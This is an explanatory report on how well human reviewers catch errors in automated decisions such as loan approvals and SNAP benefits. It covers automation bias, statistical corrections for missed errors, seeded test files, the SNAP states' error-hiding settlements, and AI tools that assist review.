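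Radiologists show a similar reluctance. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as evidence independent of their own judgment. A lender can make the second mistake when it counts a reviewer's agreement with the software as confirmation. If both relied on the same incomplete bank record, the reviewer's agreement adds very little.

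### Why reviewers miss errors

Linda Skitka and colleagues reported in 1999 that people doing a simulated flying task noticed 97% of certain events when they had only their instruments to watch. People who also had an automated aid noticed 59% of the same events when the aid did not flag them.

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and two colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. The losses were mostly in decision-making tasks. More recent experiments are more useful for explaining what goes wrong, which the average doesn't do, because they vary the error, the label or the display.

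One likely cause is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. In a 1974 demonstration, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median guess was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. The Greek teachers' marks fit this pattern. The Joint Research Centre's experiment is better evidence that a displayed answer changes people's judgement, because it included a group that saw no recommendation. Blind review removes this cause because reviewers see no earlier answer.

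Reviewers sometimes lack the information they need to catch an error, or don't know the rules well enough to use it. In the emissions experiment, people did much worse when they had to apply technical definitions. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues point out that a record of an agent's actions leaves out the sources it never consulted, so a reviewer can check every recorded step and still not notice that a source was missed. The plumber's reviewer would have the same problem if his screen showed only the account the software had read.

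Workload makes all of this worse. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), experts in computer science and psychology had 20 minutes to check 82 student answers marked by an AI, or about 15 seconds per answer. They often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. The workshops were meant to inform the design of better software, and they provide more evidence about how the work feels than about how many errors people miss.

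People who do such work every day develop shortcuts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers who supervise AI agents that write software. The developers aimed for "efficient, not perfect, oversight", and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. A reviewer who does this will miss errors that the tests don't cover. Twelve of the 17 worked for one company, and the interviews can't show how often the shortcut failed.

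Finally, a reviewer may see a problem and not correct it. Having to type a correction discouraged some people in the emissions experiment. Employees also have to consider what their employer wants. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study, participants saw themselves as representing their company and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. Junior reviewers who have never seen a colleague overrule the system may well assume that they aren't supposed to.

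### Conditions in which review works

People are good at finding errors when they can check the answer against something else in the file. Over 90% of the participants in the FCA experiment noticed a debt collection that the applicant's profile contradicted. A lender can therefore show reviewers the original bank statements and ask them to compare specific items, such as the number of accounts.

Review also helps when the reviewer knows something that the system doesn't. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists did better when given contextual information that the AI lacked, even though the AI's predictions didn't help them. The 2024 analysis similarly found that adding an AI to a person tended to improve results when the person alone outperformed the AI alone. An underwriter who understands how self-employed people organise their accounts may be better than the software at judging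 income but worse at predicting defaults, so she should spend her time on income.

Results from paid volunteers may also not generalise to professional reviewers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used people from an online job site who had no knowledge of the subject and no stake in it. Evidence of bias was much weaker in studies where experts did a task from their own job, which included all four that found no bias. The Greek teachers are a counterexample, since marking is their job and the AI label still affected them.

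Warnings may help reviewers catch errors. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who had been told about possible AI errors later said they had noticed some, compared with 81.6% of those who hadn't. But these are self-reports, which don't establish that participants caught the errors. A reviewer at a lender also already knows that the system makes mistakes, so a warning might add little.

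Some remedies reduce one kind of mistake but increase another. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested software that withholds its least certain answers from clinicians. Withholding these answers reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives, in which the clinician wrongly concludes that the patient doesn't have the condition. A lender that tries something similar should measure its reviewers' detection rates for wrong refusals and wrong approvals separately.

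### What override rates and review times can show

Organisations seldom know how many errors their reviewers miss, but they usually know how often reviewers overrule the system. A low override rate is hard to interpret because it combines the quality of the system with the quality of the reviewer:

override rate = (error rate × detection rate) + (share of correct decisions × false alarm rate)

Here are three lenders whose reviewers each overrule eight of 400 decisions:

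| Situation | Wrong decisions | Errors caught | False alarms | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good system, careful reviewer | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Bad system, inattentive reviewer | 40 | 8 | 0 | 32 |
| Good system, reviewer who objects to the wrong files | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

All three can report an override rate of 2%, and the second could describe its system as 98% accurate even though 10% of its decisions are wrong. A falling override rate is just as ambiguous, because the system may be improving or the reviewers may be getting tired.

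The time spent on each case is more informative when it is very short. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported, using internal documents, that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had denied over 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software first picked out claims where the treatment did not match the insurer's list of acceptable diagnoses, and the doctors then signed off on the denials in batches. Cigna replied that the process covered common, inexpensive procedures that patients had already received, and that the software did simple matching and was not AI.

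Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors' approval was no evidence of whether the denials were correct. The figure doesn't show how many denials were wrong, because a simple rule can be right most of the time. The internal Canadian figures suggesting that visa officers spend under two minutes on an application are harder to judge, since some applications are simple.

A longer review time doesn't prove that the reviewer was careful. In the emissions experiment, people spent about 55 seconds on a table whether they judged the figure correctly or not. A reviewer who knows that his manager tracks review times can also leave a file open without reading it. A lender could look instead at which documents the reviewer opened, since he can't have checked the plumber's second bank statement if he never opened it.

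There is less evidence about how carefully people review AI output in ordinary work. Jisc, a technology body for British universities and colleges, supported a trial of AI marking in which a person had to retain oversight. According to Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking ‘complex’, trial finds*, the findings raised concerns that oversight could shrink to academics just skimming students' work. They also raised concerns that the arrangement might not save any time, as one would expect if the academics checked properly.

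### When errors are rare

Laboratory participants meet errors constantly, while the lender's reviewers hardly ever do.

| Task | Share of answers that were wrong | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions figures (Beck and colleagues) | 57% | 31% to 82%, depending on the error |
| Credit decisions (Belton and colleagues) | 60% | 31% to 95%, depending on the error and the explanation |
| Agents' finished answers (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues) | 50% | 54% |
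| The lender's decisions | 2% | Unknown |

When the lender's staff review a random sample, they encounter an error about once every 17 hours. Research on vigilance suggests that such long gaps make them more likely to miss errors. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved in regular steps and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more after the first half hour.

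People miss more of what they're looking for when it is rare, even when they aren't tired. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search images for a particular kind of object. The volunteers missed 7% of the objects when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe, Karla Evans and Robyn Birdwell later tested this on radiologists by slipping mammograms with known results into a hospital's normal workload, where cancers are rare. The radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers in those mammograms, compared with about 12% when they read the same images in a batch where half showed cancer.

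Checking a loan file involves more reasoning and less scanning than reading a mammogram, so these numbers don't transfer directly. But the explanation that Wolfe and others favour could apply to any kind of review. People who rarely see a target need stronger evidence before they report one, so they miss more real targets and raise fewer false alarms. In the emissions experiment, the participants who had to type corrections shifted in the same direction.

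A reviewer may learn from accurate feedback to object less. Suppose he catches 80% of errors and wrongly objects to 5% of correct decisions. In 400 files with eight errors, he will object correctly about six times and incorrectly about 20 times, so the adjudicator will reject about three-quarters of his objections. If he then objects less, he will agree with the adjudicator more often but catch fewer errors.

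A reviewer who objects too often is usually better for a sample review than one who objects too rarely, because the adjudicator can remove false alarms but will rarely see an error the reviewer missed. Suppose being more suspicious raises a reviewer's detection rate from 60% to 80% and his false alarm rate from 1% to 5%. In a sample of 400, he will catch one or two more errors and send the adjudicator about 16 more files that turn out to be fine. At twenty minutes each, those files will take her a little over five hours. The lender should therefore not judge reviewers by how many of their objections succeed.

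The same suspicion would be much more disruptive in prior approval. A false alarm rate of 5% on 100,000 decisions a month would hold up about 4,900 correct decisions until someone settled each disagreement.

### Approving a decision and checking it later

Most of this evidence is about people who help make a decision or correct an answer before anyone uses it. Sample reviews usually happen weeks after a decision has taken effect, and far fewer researchers have studied them. The final study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues is the closest of these experiments to a sample review, because participants judged answers that the agent had already finished. But it had only 12 participants, and they were checking web search results.

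There are reasons to expect later reviewers to catch more errors than approvers. No applicant is waiting, so the lender can allow twenty minutes for a file that an approver would have to clear in five. Later reviewers' job is to find errors, whereas an approver's main task is to keep cases moving. They can also judge a file without seeing the system's answer, which is difficult for someone whose job is to approve that answer.

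Other differences could make later reviewers worse at catching errors. An approver who spots the plumber's second account can get her the loan that day, while a reviewer at the end of the month may feel he is only filling in a form for the regulator. If the lender has already told the regulator that its error rate is 2%, he may also suspect that his manager doesn't want to hear about a ninth or tenth error.

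Beck and colleagues ask whether loan officers would be less willing to reject an AI's credit recommendation if doing so meant extra paperwork. Their experiment can't answer that, and a lender shouldn't assume its reviewers catch errors at the same rate as people checking emissions tables or mammograms. It can estimate its own detection rate by placing files with known errors among those its reviewers check each month.

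## Checking the reviewers and correcting the error rate

Reviewers miss some errors and raise some false alarms, and the two kinds of mistake can cancel out in the total. Suppose the lender's reviewers catch 60% of wrong decisions and wrongly object to 1% of correct ones. If 2% of the system's decisions are wrong, the reviewers will flag this share of the files:

0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 2.18%

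The number of flagged decisions is close to the number of errors, but only 55% of those flagged are wrong, and the reviewers have passed 40% of the errors. The match is a coincidence, because the number of flags changes more slowly than the number of errors.

| True error rate | Files flagged | Errors confirmed by a perfect adjudicator |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| 1% | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| 2% | 2.2% | 1.2% |
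| 4% | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| 10% | 6.9% | 6.0% |

A lender that reported its flags would make a very good system look worse than it is and a bad one look better.

The adjudicator removes false alarms, but she can't catch errors in files that nobody sends her. If the true error rate is 2%, the reported rate therefore falls from 2.18% to 1.2%. This is further from the true rate, even though the lender's list now contains only real errors. If the lender started adjudicating in March, a regulator could mistake the drop for an improvement in the software.

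### The Rogan-Gladen correction

In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a way to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. The same method works for reviewers, who are an imperfect test for errors. Let p be the true error rate, r the share of files that reviewers flag, d their detection rate and f their false alarm rate. In these terms, the calculation that gave 2.18% is:

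r = d × p + f × (1 − p)

Subtracting f from both sides gives r − f = p × (d − f), so

p = (r − f) / (d − f)

For the lender, the formula gives (0.0218 − 0.01) / (0.60 − 0.01) = 0.0118 / 0.59 = 0.02, the true error rate of 2%. If an adjudicator has already removed every false alarm, f is zero and the formula becomes r / d, which gives 1.2% / 60% = 2%.

The formula divides by zero when d equals f. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that the results then carry no information about the true rate. For example, a reviewer who flags 2% of files without reading them flags 2% of the wrong decisions and 2% of the correct ones, however many errors there are.

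The formula can also produce impossible answers. If reviewers with a false alarm rate of 1% flagged only 0.5% of files, the estimated error rate would be −0.8%. The lender may by chance have drawn a sample with unusually few errors, or it may have measured its reviewers' accuracy under conditions unlike their normal work.

When errors are rare, the estimate depends heavily on the false alarm rate. Edwards and colleagues apply the correction to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. The corrected figure is 2.4%, but its standard error is 3.7 percentage points. About four-fifths of the variance comes from the false alarm rate, which a validation study had measured on only 32 people without HIV.

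A lender that corrected its raw flags would have the same difficulty. Because 98% of its decisions are right, even a small error in the estimated false alarm rate would distort the result. It is better to adjudicate the flags first and correct only for missed errors. Any test of detection should include the adjudicator, who can also make mistakes. If the lender's adjudicator rejects one in ten of the real errors she receives, the detection rate of the whole process falls from 60% to 54%.

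### Measuring the detection rate

#### Seeded errors

The lender can plant test files among the real ones, each with a decision it knows to be wrong, and count how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 30 of 50, the detection rate is 60%, with an exact 95% interval from about 45% to 74%. Dividing the confirmed error rate of 1.2% by each end of that interval gives a corrected error rate between about 1.6% and 2.7%.

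That range leaves out sampling error. Suppose the month's 400 real files contain five confirmed errors, or 1.25%. The exact interval for that figure runs from 0.4% to 2.9%. Dividing both ends by the 60% detection rate gives 0.7% to 4.8%, even if the lender knows that rate precisely. For a single month, more seeds would hardly narrow the result. Over a year's 4,800 files, sampling error and uncertainty about the detection rate are about equal, so more seeds become worthwhile.

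Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, criticise researchers who treat an estimated detection rate as exact. A lender that did this would publish too narrow an interval. Edwards and colleagues describe one remedy, the bootstrap, in which a computer repeatedly resamples both the real files and the test files and recalculates the corrected rate each time.

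The method assumes that reviewers catch seeded errors as often as real ones, so the seeds must be realistic. A useful seed contains whatever caused the software to err, such as a second bank account that appears only on page nine of the statements. An easy file with the system's decision reversed in the log doesn't work in blind review, because almost any reviewer would decide it correctly and appear to have caught an error. In sighted review, the wrong decision also needs a matching score and a plausible reason.

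The mix of seeds also affects the corrected error rate. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of data-entry slips but only 30% of errors that depend on a policy rule. With 25 seeds of each kind, their measured detection rate is 60%. If four-fifths of the real errors depend on a policy rule, the reviewers catch only 42% of real errors. If 2% of files contain errors, the lender then confirms errors in 0.84% of files, and dividing by 60% gives a corrected rate of 1.4% instead of 2%.

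Errors from past reviews make convincing seeds once someone has changed the names and dates. But reviewers caught all of them, so they are probably easier to spot than the errors nobody found. Appeals and complaints can supply some harder ones.

Fifty seeds in one month's sample would raise the share of wrong decisions from 2% to about 13%. People tend to catch more errors when errors are common, so the test would overstate how many they catch in an ordinary month. Four seeds a month would raise the share only to about 3%, and the lender would have nearly 50 results after a year. Reviewers should know that the lender uses seeds, but only someone outside the team should know which files they are. That person must remove the seeds before anyone calculates the error rate or writes to an applicant.

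Airports have long used this kind of test. Software called threat image projection inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag while a screener is working. The screener presses a button if he sees a threat, and the software displays a message if it was a test. Airports use the results to measure screeners' performance and decide who needs training. A screener sees so many bags that even infrequent test images soon produce a useful score. A loan reviewer who spends twenty minutes on each file needs months to see enough test cases.

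Projected images test only whether the screener reads the X-ray properly. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had taken fake explosives or banned weapons through US checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, which tested the whole checkpoint, including searches of passengers. A seed placed directly in a reviewer's queue has a similar limit to a projected image, because it doesn't test whether the review software normally leaves out some of an applicant's bank statements. To test that, the lender would have to enter the seed as an application and let it pass through every step.

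#### Expert re-review

An expert can instead re-check a random sample of the files on which the reviewer and the system agreed. Any errors she finds are real, so the lender doesn't have to invent realistic ones. The method assumes that she finds every error, so she should work without seeing the earlier decisions and take more time than the reviewer did.

About 0.8% of the passed files contain an error, so an expert who reads 1,000 of these files over a year should find about eight. The lender adds the 0.8% its reviewers missed to the 1.2% they caught, which gives an error rate of 2% and a detection rate of 60%. The interval for the detection rate runs from about 44% to 78%, slightly wider than the one from 50 seeds. At thirty minutes per file, reading 1,000 files takes 500 hours, compared with 17 hours for the seeds (plus the time to prepare them).

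An expert who overlooked two of the eight errors would put the detection rate at 67% and the error rate at 1.8%.

#### Two independent reviews

Biologists use capture-recapture to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then check what share of a second catch has marks. The lender can apply this method by having two reviewers check the same files without consulting each other.

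Suppose that in 5,000 files, about a year's samples, each reviewer finds 60 confirmed errors, and 36 of those are the same. The first reviewer found 36 of the second's 60 errors, so his detection rate is about 60%. His own 60 errors are therefore about 60% of the total:

total errors = 60 × 60 / 36 = 100

This assumes that the second reviewer's chance of finding an error is the same whether or not the first one found it. In practice, both reviewers tend to find the easy errors. Suppose 50 of the 100 errors are easy and 50 are hard, and each reviewer has a 90% chance of catching an easy one and a 30% chance of catching a hard one. Each reviewer still finds 60, but they now share about 45, so the formula gives only 80 errors and an estimated error rate of 1.6% instead of 2%. If both reviewers learned the same wrong reading of the policy, the estimate won't include the errors they miss because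 of it.

If any of the three methods fails, the corrected error rate will probably be too low, because seeds that are too easy, experts who overlook errors and reviewers with shared blind spots all make detection look better than it is. A lender that can afford two of the methods should compare their results and investigate any large difference.

### How states hid errors in food assistance

The American food-assistance programme SNAP combines a sample review with an expert re-check and a statistical correction, but the states still distorted the result. State caseworkers largely make the decisions under review, although they use software to process cases. SNAP's history is therefore evidence about how people review decisions, not about how well software makes them.

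States check a random sample of SNAP households each month, and federal staff re-review part of that sample. A difference from the correct benefit counts as an error only if it exceeds a tolerance, which was $56 in fiscal year 2024, according to the simulation study *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026). The payment error rate is overpayments plus underpayments as a share of all benefits.

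USDA, the federal department in charge, then adjusts each state's figure with a regression, according to a rule it published in the Federal Register (2021). In simplified form:

adjusted rate = federal rate in the re-reviewed cases + b × (state's rate in its full sample − state's rate in the re-reviewed cases)

Here b measures how closely the federal findings follow the state's. Suppose a state finds a 4% error rate in its full sample and 3.8% in the cases that federal staff re-review, while the federal staff find 5% in those same cases. If b is 1, the adjusted rate is 5% + (4% − 3.8%) = 5.2%.

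For 2013 USDA reported a national error rate of 3.2%, the lowest in the programme's history. One reason was that it had raised the tolerance from $25 to $50 the year before. The USDA Office of Inspector General identified another in an audit published in September 2015. In all eight states the auditors visited, consultants or committees had worked to reduce or remove errors that reviewers had already found.

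#### Removing errors after finding them

One technique was to collect more pay slips than usual and average the household's income over a longer period. In one case this cut an error from $91 to $74. In another, a committee found an overpayment of $164 and suggested asking the household about childcare costs it had never reported. Those costs and a new way of averaging child support lowered the error to $84.

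Some of these extra checks could make an individual finding more accurate, but they biased the error rate because reviewers applied them only to cases where they had already found errors. Checking the other cases as persistently would have turned up errors there too.

One state sent 53 error cases to its committee in a year and reduced or removed the errors in 16 of them, which lowered its reported rate from 3.45% to 2.91%. In the seven states that hired consultants, reported rates fell by an average of 55% from the year before to the year after. Wisconsin's fell from 7.38% to 1.11%.

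USDA's food-assistance agency objected that the auditors hadn't documented other possible reasons for the drops. The auditors conceded that other factors may have contributed but found no evidence that better training or computer systems explained the sudden drops. Some states may also have hired a consultant after an unusually bad year, in which case their rates would probably have fallen anyway. The 55% is therefore weak evidence of the consultants' effect on the rates, but the case notes and later admissions leave little doubt about their methods.

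The states had money at stake. USDA had paid more than $220 million in bonuses since 2004 to states with low or improving error rates and had charged almost $27 million in penalties. One state's SNAP director told the auditors that bias was "an inevitable consequence of States competing against each other for bonus money".

#### Why the federal re-check missed it

USDA then examined the quality control systems of all 53 state agencies. It could validate only 11 for fiscal year 2015 and published no national error rate for 2015 or 2016, according to its *Provisions to Improve the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program's Quality Control System* (2023). The next published rate, for 2017, was 6.3%, up from 3.7% for 2014. Better measurement probably accounts for part of that rise, though payments may also have become less accurate.

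The federal re-check could correct a state's figure only if federal staff saw evidence of the errors. More than half of the states documented their cases poorly, and more than half withheld some case information. Some refused to give USDA access to their computer systems. If a state left out the pay slip that revealed an error, a federal reviewer could read the file carefully and still agree with the state. There would then be little difference for the regression to correct.

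USDA says some mistakes were unintentional and that complicated review rules caused part of the trouble, so problems in the other 42 states don't prove that all of them cheated.

#### Settlements and admissions

Between 2017 and 2021 the US Department of Justice settled with eight states and the consulting company that had worked for all of them. Virginia agreed to pay about $7.2 million. According to the Justice Department's *Virginia Department of Social Services Agrees to Pay $7.1 Million*, the state admitted training reviewers to "use whatever means necessary" to find a decision correct. If they couldn't, they had to look for a reason to drop the case from the sample.

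Virginia's reviewers told their supervisors that the methods were biased and broke federal rules. The state admitted that the reviewers' manager pressured and intimidated them into complying. The employees said this included threats to fire them.

Wisconsin agreed to pay nearly $7 million and admitted discouraging households from cooperating so that it could drop their cases, asking leading questions, and leaving evidence out of the documents it gave USDA (Justice Department, *Wisconsin Department of Health Services Agrees to Pay Nearly $7 Million*). Florida agreed to pay $17.5 million (Justice Department, *Florida Department of Children and Families Agrees to Pay $17.5 Million*). The consultant and her company agreed to pay $751,571 (Justice Department, *Consultant Agrees to Pay $751,571 to Settle False Claims Act Liability*).

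#### Reforms

Congress abolished the bonuses in 2018. Under the 2021 rule, states must give federal staff access to their records and computer systems, including remotely, and keep all correspondence and case notes. USDA must examine the quality control systems of at least two states a year where practicable. States must tell USDA about contracts for consultants who train their reviewers. Anyone who knowingly submits false information can be barred from federal contracts. The rule also deleted the word "edited" from an instruction on reporting findings, because some states had taken it as permission to change the facts of a case.

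The inspector general had recommended that USDA consider going further and having federal staff or an unaffiliated company do all the reviews. In 1987, a panel of the US National Academies had proposed federal reviews because state reviewers were supposed to serve a federal interest that could conflict with their state's. USDA kept the two-stage system, so state employees still do the first review and assemble most of the evidence.

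### The money that now depends on the rate

States now have much more money at stake than when they hid their errors. Under a law passed in July 2025, states with a payment error rate of 6% or more must pay between 5% and 15% of the cost of their SNAP benefits from October 2027. The federal government had always paid the full cost. The national error rate for fiscal year 2025 was 10.62% (USDA, 2026).

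Bergh and Rosenbaum (2026), in *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift’s Harm to Low-Income Families*, estimate that the change would cost states about $9 billion in its first year, roughly forty times what USDA had paid in bonuses over about a decade. They call their estimates highly uncertain, and their employer, the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, campaigns against the change.

Nebraska's rate was 5.90%, and another tenth of a percentage point would have put it over the threshold and cost about $20 million a year. A state reviews about 940 cases a year on average. With that sample, a rate near 6% has a margin of error of roughly 1.5 points even if it is treated as a simple count of errors, so chance could easily put a state on either side of the threshold.

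The law also delays payment for states with error rates of 13.33% or higher. New Jersey cut its rate from 14.33% to 6.86% and may now owe about $100 million. It would have qualified for the delay if its rate had stayed at 14.33%.

The payment error rate leaves out wrongful denials, and states face no comparable penalty for them. A state can therefore lower its rate by turning away households whose income is hard to verify, including some that qualify. Similarly, a lender that judged its managers only on errors among approved loans would give them a reason to refuse people like the plumber, whose earnings take longer to check.

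Congress may postpone the payments. Times Republican's *Farm bill deal would delay increased state cost-share for nutrition assistance* (2026) reports that the leaders of the agriculture committees released a draft farm bill on 6 December 2026 that would delay them until fiscal year 2030. The House Freedom Caucus, a conservative group, opposes the delay, and the draft is not yet law. If the payments start, they will test the reforms under far more pressure than the old bonuses created.

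### Keeping the review independent

A lender can start by making sure that neither its reviewers nor their managers gain from a low error rate. The review team could report to internal audit instead of the head of lending. Virginia's reviewers already knew that what they were doing was wrong, so more training would not have helped. They needed someone other than their manager to hear their complaint and act on it.

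Seeded errors let the lender judge its reviewers more fairly, because the share of seeds they catch doesn't depend on how many errors the system makes. But the person who chooses the seeds must be independent too. If a manager picked errors that were easy to spot and the reviewers caught 90% of them, the lender would correct its 1.2% error rate to only 1.3%.

An outside auditor should re-check a random part of the sample, including decisions that the reviewers marked correct. The auditor needs direct access to the decision log and the applicants' original documents. If the review team assembles the files, it can leave out an applicant's bank statement, by accident or on purpose, and the auditor will reach the same wrong answer as the reviewer.

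Nobody should be able to correct or drop a sampled case before it is counted in the error rate. If the reviewer finds that the plumber qualified, the lender should offer her the loan promptly but still count the refusal as an error for that month. Files that reviewers can't finish should also stay in the sample, because dropping three of eight errors from a sample of 400 would lower the error rate from 2% to 1.3%. The lender could count every unfinished file as an error, which would remove the temptation to leave difficult ones incomplete.

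Like the states' error review committees, the lender's adjudicator mainly sees files in which a reviewer has found a problem. She should therefore use the same evidence and rules as the reviewer, and should not look for new facts that might excuse the system. If she overturns many of the objections but never finds an error in the agreed files mixed in with them, the auditor should re-check a sample of her rulings.

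## Using AI to extend human review

At twenty minutes a file, people can check only a small part of what the lender's system decides, and they miss some of the errors in that part. AI can help in three ways:

- it finds the relevant evidence in a file, and a person decides the case;
- it reads many files and flags the ones that a person should check;
- it judges all 100,000 decisions, while people judge a random sample to measure how far off it is.

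### Finding the evidence

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI assistant that finds evidence in court cases. When someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, which the court should grant only if the paperwork meets legal requirements. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County review as many as 30,000 of these requests a year, spending about four minutes on each. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented it.

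The assistant uses GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. For each requirement, it searches the filings and copies out relevant quotes and tables. The software discards any it can't find in the original documents. The assistant then recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with links to the pages.

The researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to work with or without the assistant, after 80 minutes of training. Students had up to ten minutes per case, and the comparison covers 204 case reviews from each group. Average accuracy was 5.3 percentage points higher with the assistant than without it (about 94% versus about 88%). The 6.0% in the study's abstract is the same gain in relative terms. Students with the assistant also took 25.9% less time per requirement.

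| Requirement | Accuracy without the assistant | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and whether the creditor sued in time | 78% | 88% |
| Balance when the original lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% |
| Debtor's last known address | 85% | 92% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 93% |
| Evidence that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 98% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 99% |
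| Request matches the original complaint | 90% | 91% |

Only the first three gains are statistically significant. Those three requirements all involve searching many pages for one fact, as the plumber's reviewer must do to find her second account.

For a sample review, the detection rate matters more than overall accuracy. The study's figures imply that students caught 67 of 89 defects without the assistant and 75 of 89 with it. False alarms fell by about half, from roughly 145 to 75. The lender's adjudicator would remove false alarms anyway, so this reduction would mostly save the lender adjudication time. Six of the eight extra defects were caught when matching requests to complaints, a task where accuracy barely changed.

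Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but they also accepted some on points that unassisted students got right. They were new to the work and had more than twice as long per case as court staff. A year-long study planned at the court should give a better idea of whether people keep opening the cited pages once the novelty wears off.

The lender could also have an assistant show the evidence without a recommendation. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people who saw an AI's judgment, evidence and reasoning while judging whether statements were true did worse than unaided people on the cases the AI got wrong. Search results alone neither helped nor hurt, possibly because people ignored them. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that on questions where the AI had low confidence, seeing its two best answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points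 when the AI was right, with no significant gain when it was wrong.

Evidence-first review is a reasonable compromise. The assistant lists every bank account it found, with page numbers, and the lender withholds the recommendation until the reviewer has locked in his own answer. He still has to look through the statements himself, because the list won't include any account the assistant missed.

### Flagging files for people to check

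Chohlas-Wood simulated how AI flags might help states bring their SNAP payment error rates below 6%. Of the 49 jurisdictions included, 27 started at or above that rate. In the simulation, experienced staff check some cases before the state pays benefits. A statistical risk model can rank the cases for them, a language model can flag discrepancies in the documents, or the state can combine the two.

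| Method | Jurisdictions brought below 6%, of 27 |
|---|---|
| AI flags only | 19 |
| Risk model only | 25 |
| Both | 26 |

Where both methods reached the target, reviews guided only by the risk model typically cost about seven times as much as the combination.

These results depend on assumptions about how well the AI and the staff perform:

- the AI flags 80% of the errors that are visible in the documents, and 80% of its flags are real errors;
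- staff take five minutes to check a flag, and correct 80% of the real errors flagged;
- without a flag, staff take ten minutes to check one part of a case, such as earned income, and find its errors half the time.

Staff who check every flag therefore correct 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the visible errors. The AI can't flag income that an applicant never reported, so some states, such as Massachusetts, run out of detectable errors before they reach the target. Depending on which errors count as visible, the AI-only result ranges from 14 jurisdictions to all 27.

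Chohlas-Wood simulated both the AI flags and the reviewers' corrections. To create the flags, he took errors that quality control had already recorded, randomly dropped some and added false ones. The 80% correction rate is an assumption, so the results don't show that real staff would achieve it. At a 60% rate, AI flags alone bring 17 jurisdictions below the target and the combination brings 24. The simulation also treats each correction as independent, but a real reviewer might get tired or start dismissing flags after several false ones. Most states start with a lower error rate in the public data than in the official figures, which makes the target easier to reach. Chohlas-Wood calls it an open question whether AI can identify these errors reliably enough.

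A lender could use such flags to choose its targeted sample, but not to estimate its error rate.

### Judging every decision and correcting the total

Suppose an AI reads all 100,000 of the lender's decisions and flags 3.0% of them as wrong. The lender shouldn't report that figure, because it includes false alarms and leaves out the errors the AI missed. It can correct the figure with the method introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023), which combines many AI predictions with a few reliable measurements.

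The lender draws 1,000 decisions at random, and people judge them without seeing the AI's flags. In this sample the AI flags 31 decisions and people flag 21, so the AI's rate is 1.0 point too high:

estimated error rate = 3.0% − (3.1% − 2.1%) = 2.0%

The human reviewers' results alone would give an estimate of 2.1%. The new estimate is slightly lower because the AI flagged a larger share of the sample than of the whole month's decisions, which suggests that the sample had a slightly higher error rate than the month as a whole.

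With this method, an inaccurate AI makes the interval wider but doesn't, on average, make the estimate too high or too low. The width depends on how often the AI and the human reviewers disagree about individual files, which can't be worked out from the totals of 31 and 21.

| Both flag | Only the AI flags | Only people flag | Margin | Margin with the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 10 | 0 | 0.6 points | 0.5 points |
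| 16 | 15 | 5 | 0.9 points | 0.7 points |
| 11 | 20 | 10 | 1.1 points | 0.8 points |

The people's results alone have a margin of 0.9 points. The AI therefore narrows the interval only if it disagrees with people on about 20 or fewer of the 1,000 files. With ten disagreements, the lender gets roughly the precision of 2,000 human reviews from 1,000, which saves more than 300 hours. With 30, it would have done better to ignore the AI. (These margins are approximate because the sample contains so few errors.)

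The last column uses a refinement by Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*. It multiplies the AI's contribution by a weight, which is close to zero when the AI's flags say little about what people will find:

estimate = people's rate in the sample + weight × (AI's rate overall − AI's rate in the sample)

USDA adjusts state error rates in the same way, with federal reviewers in the place of the human reviewers and state reviewers in the place of the AI.

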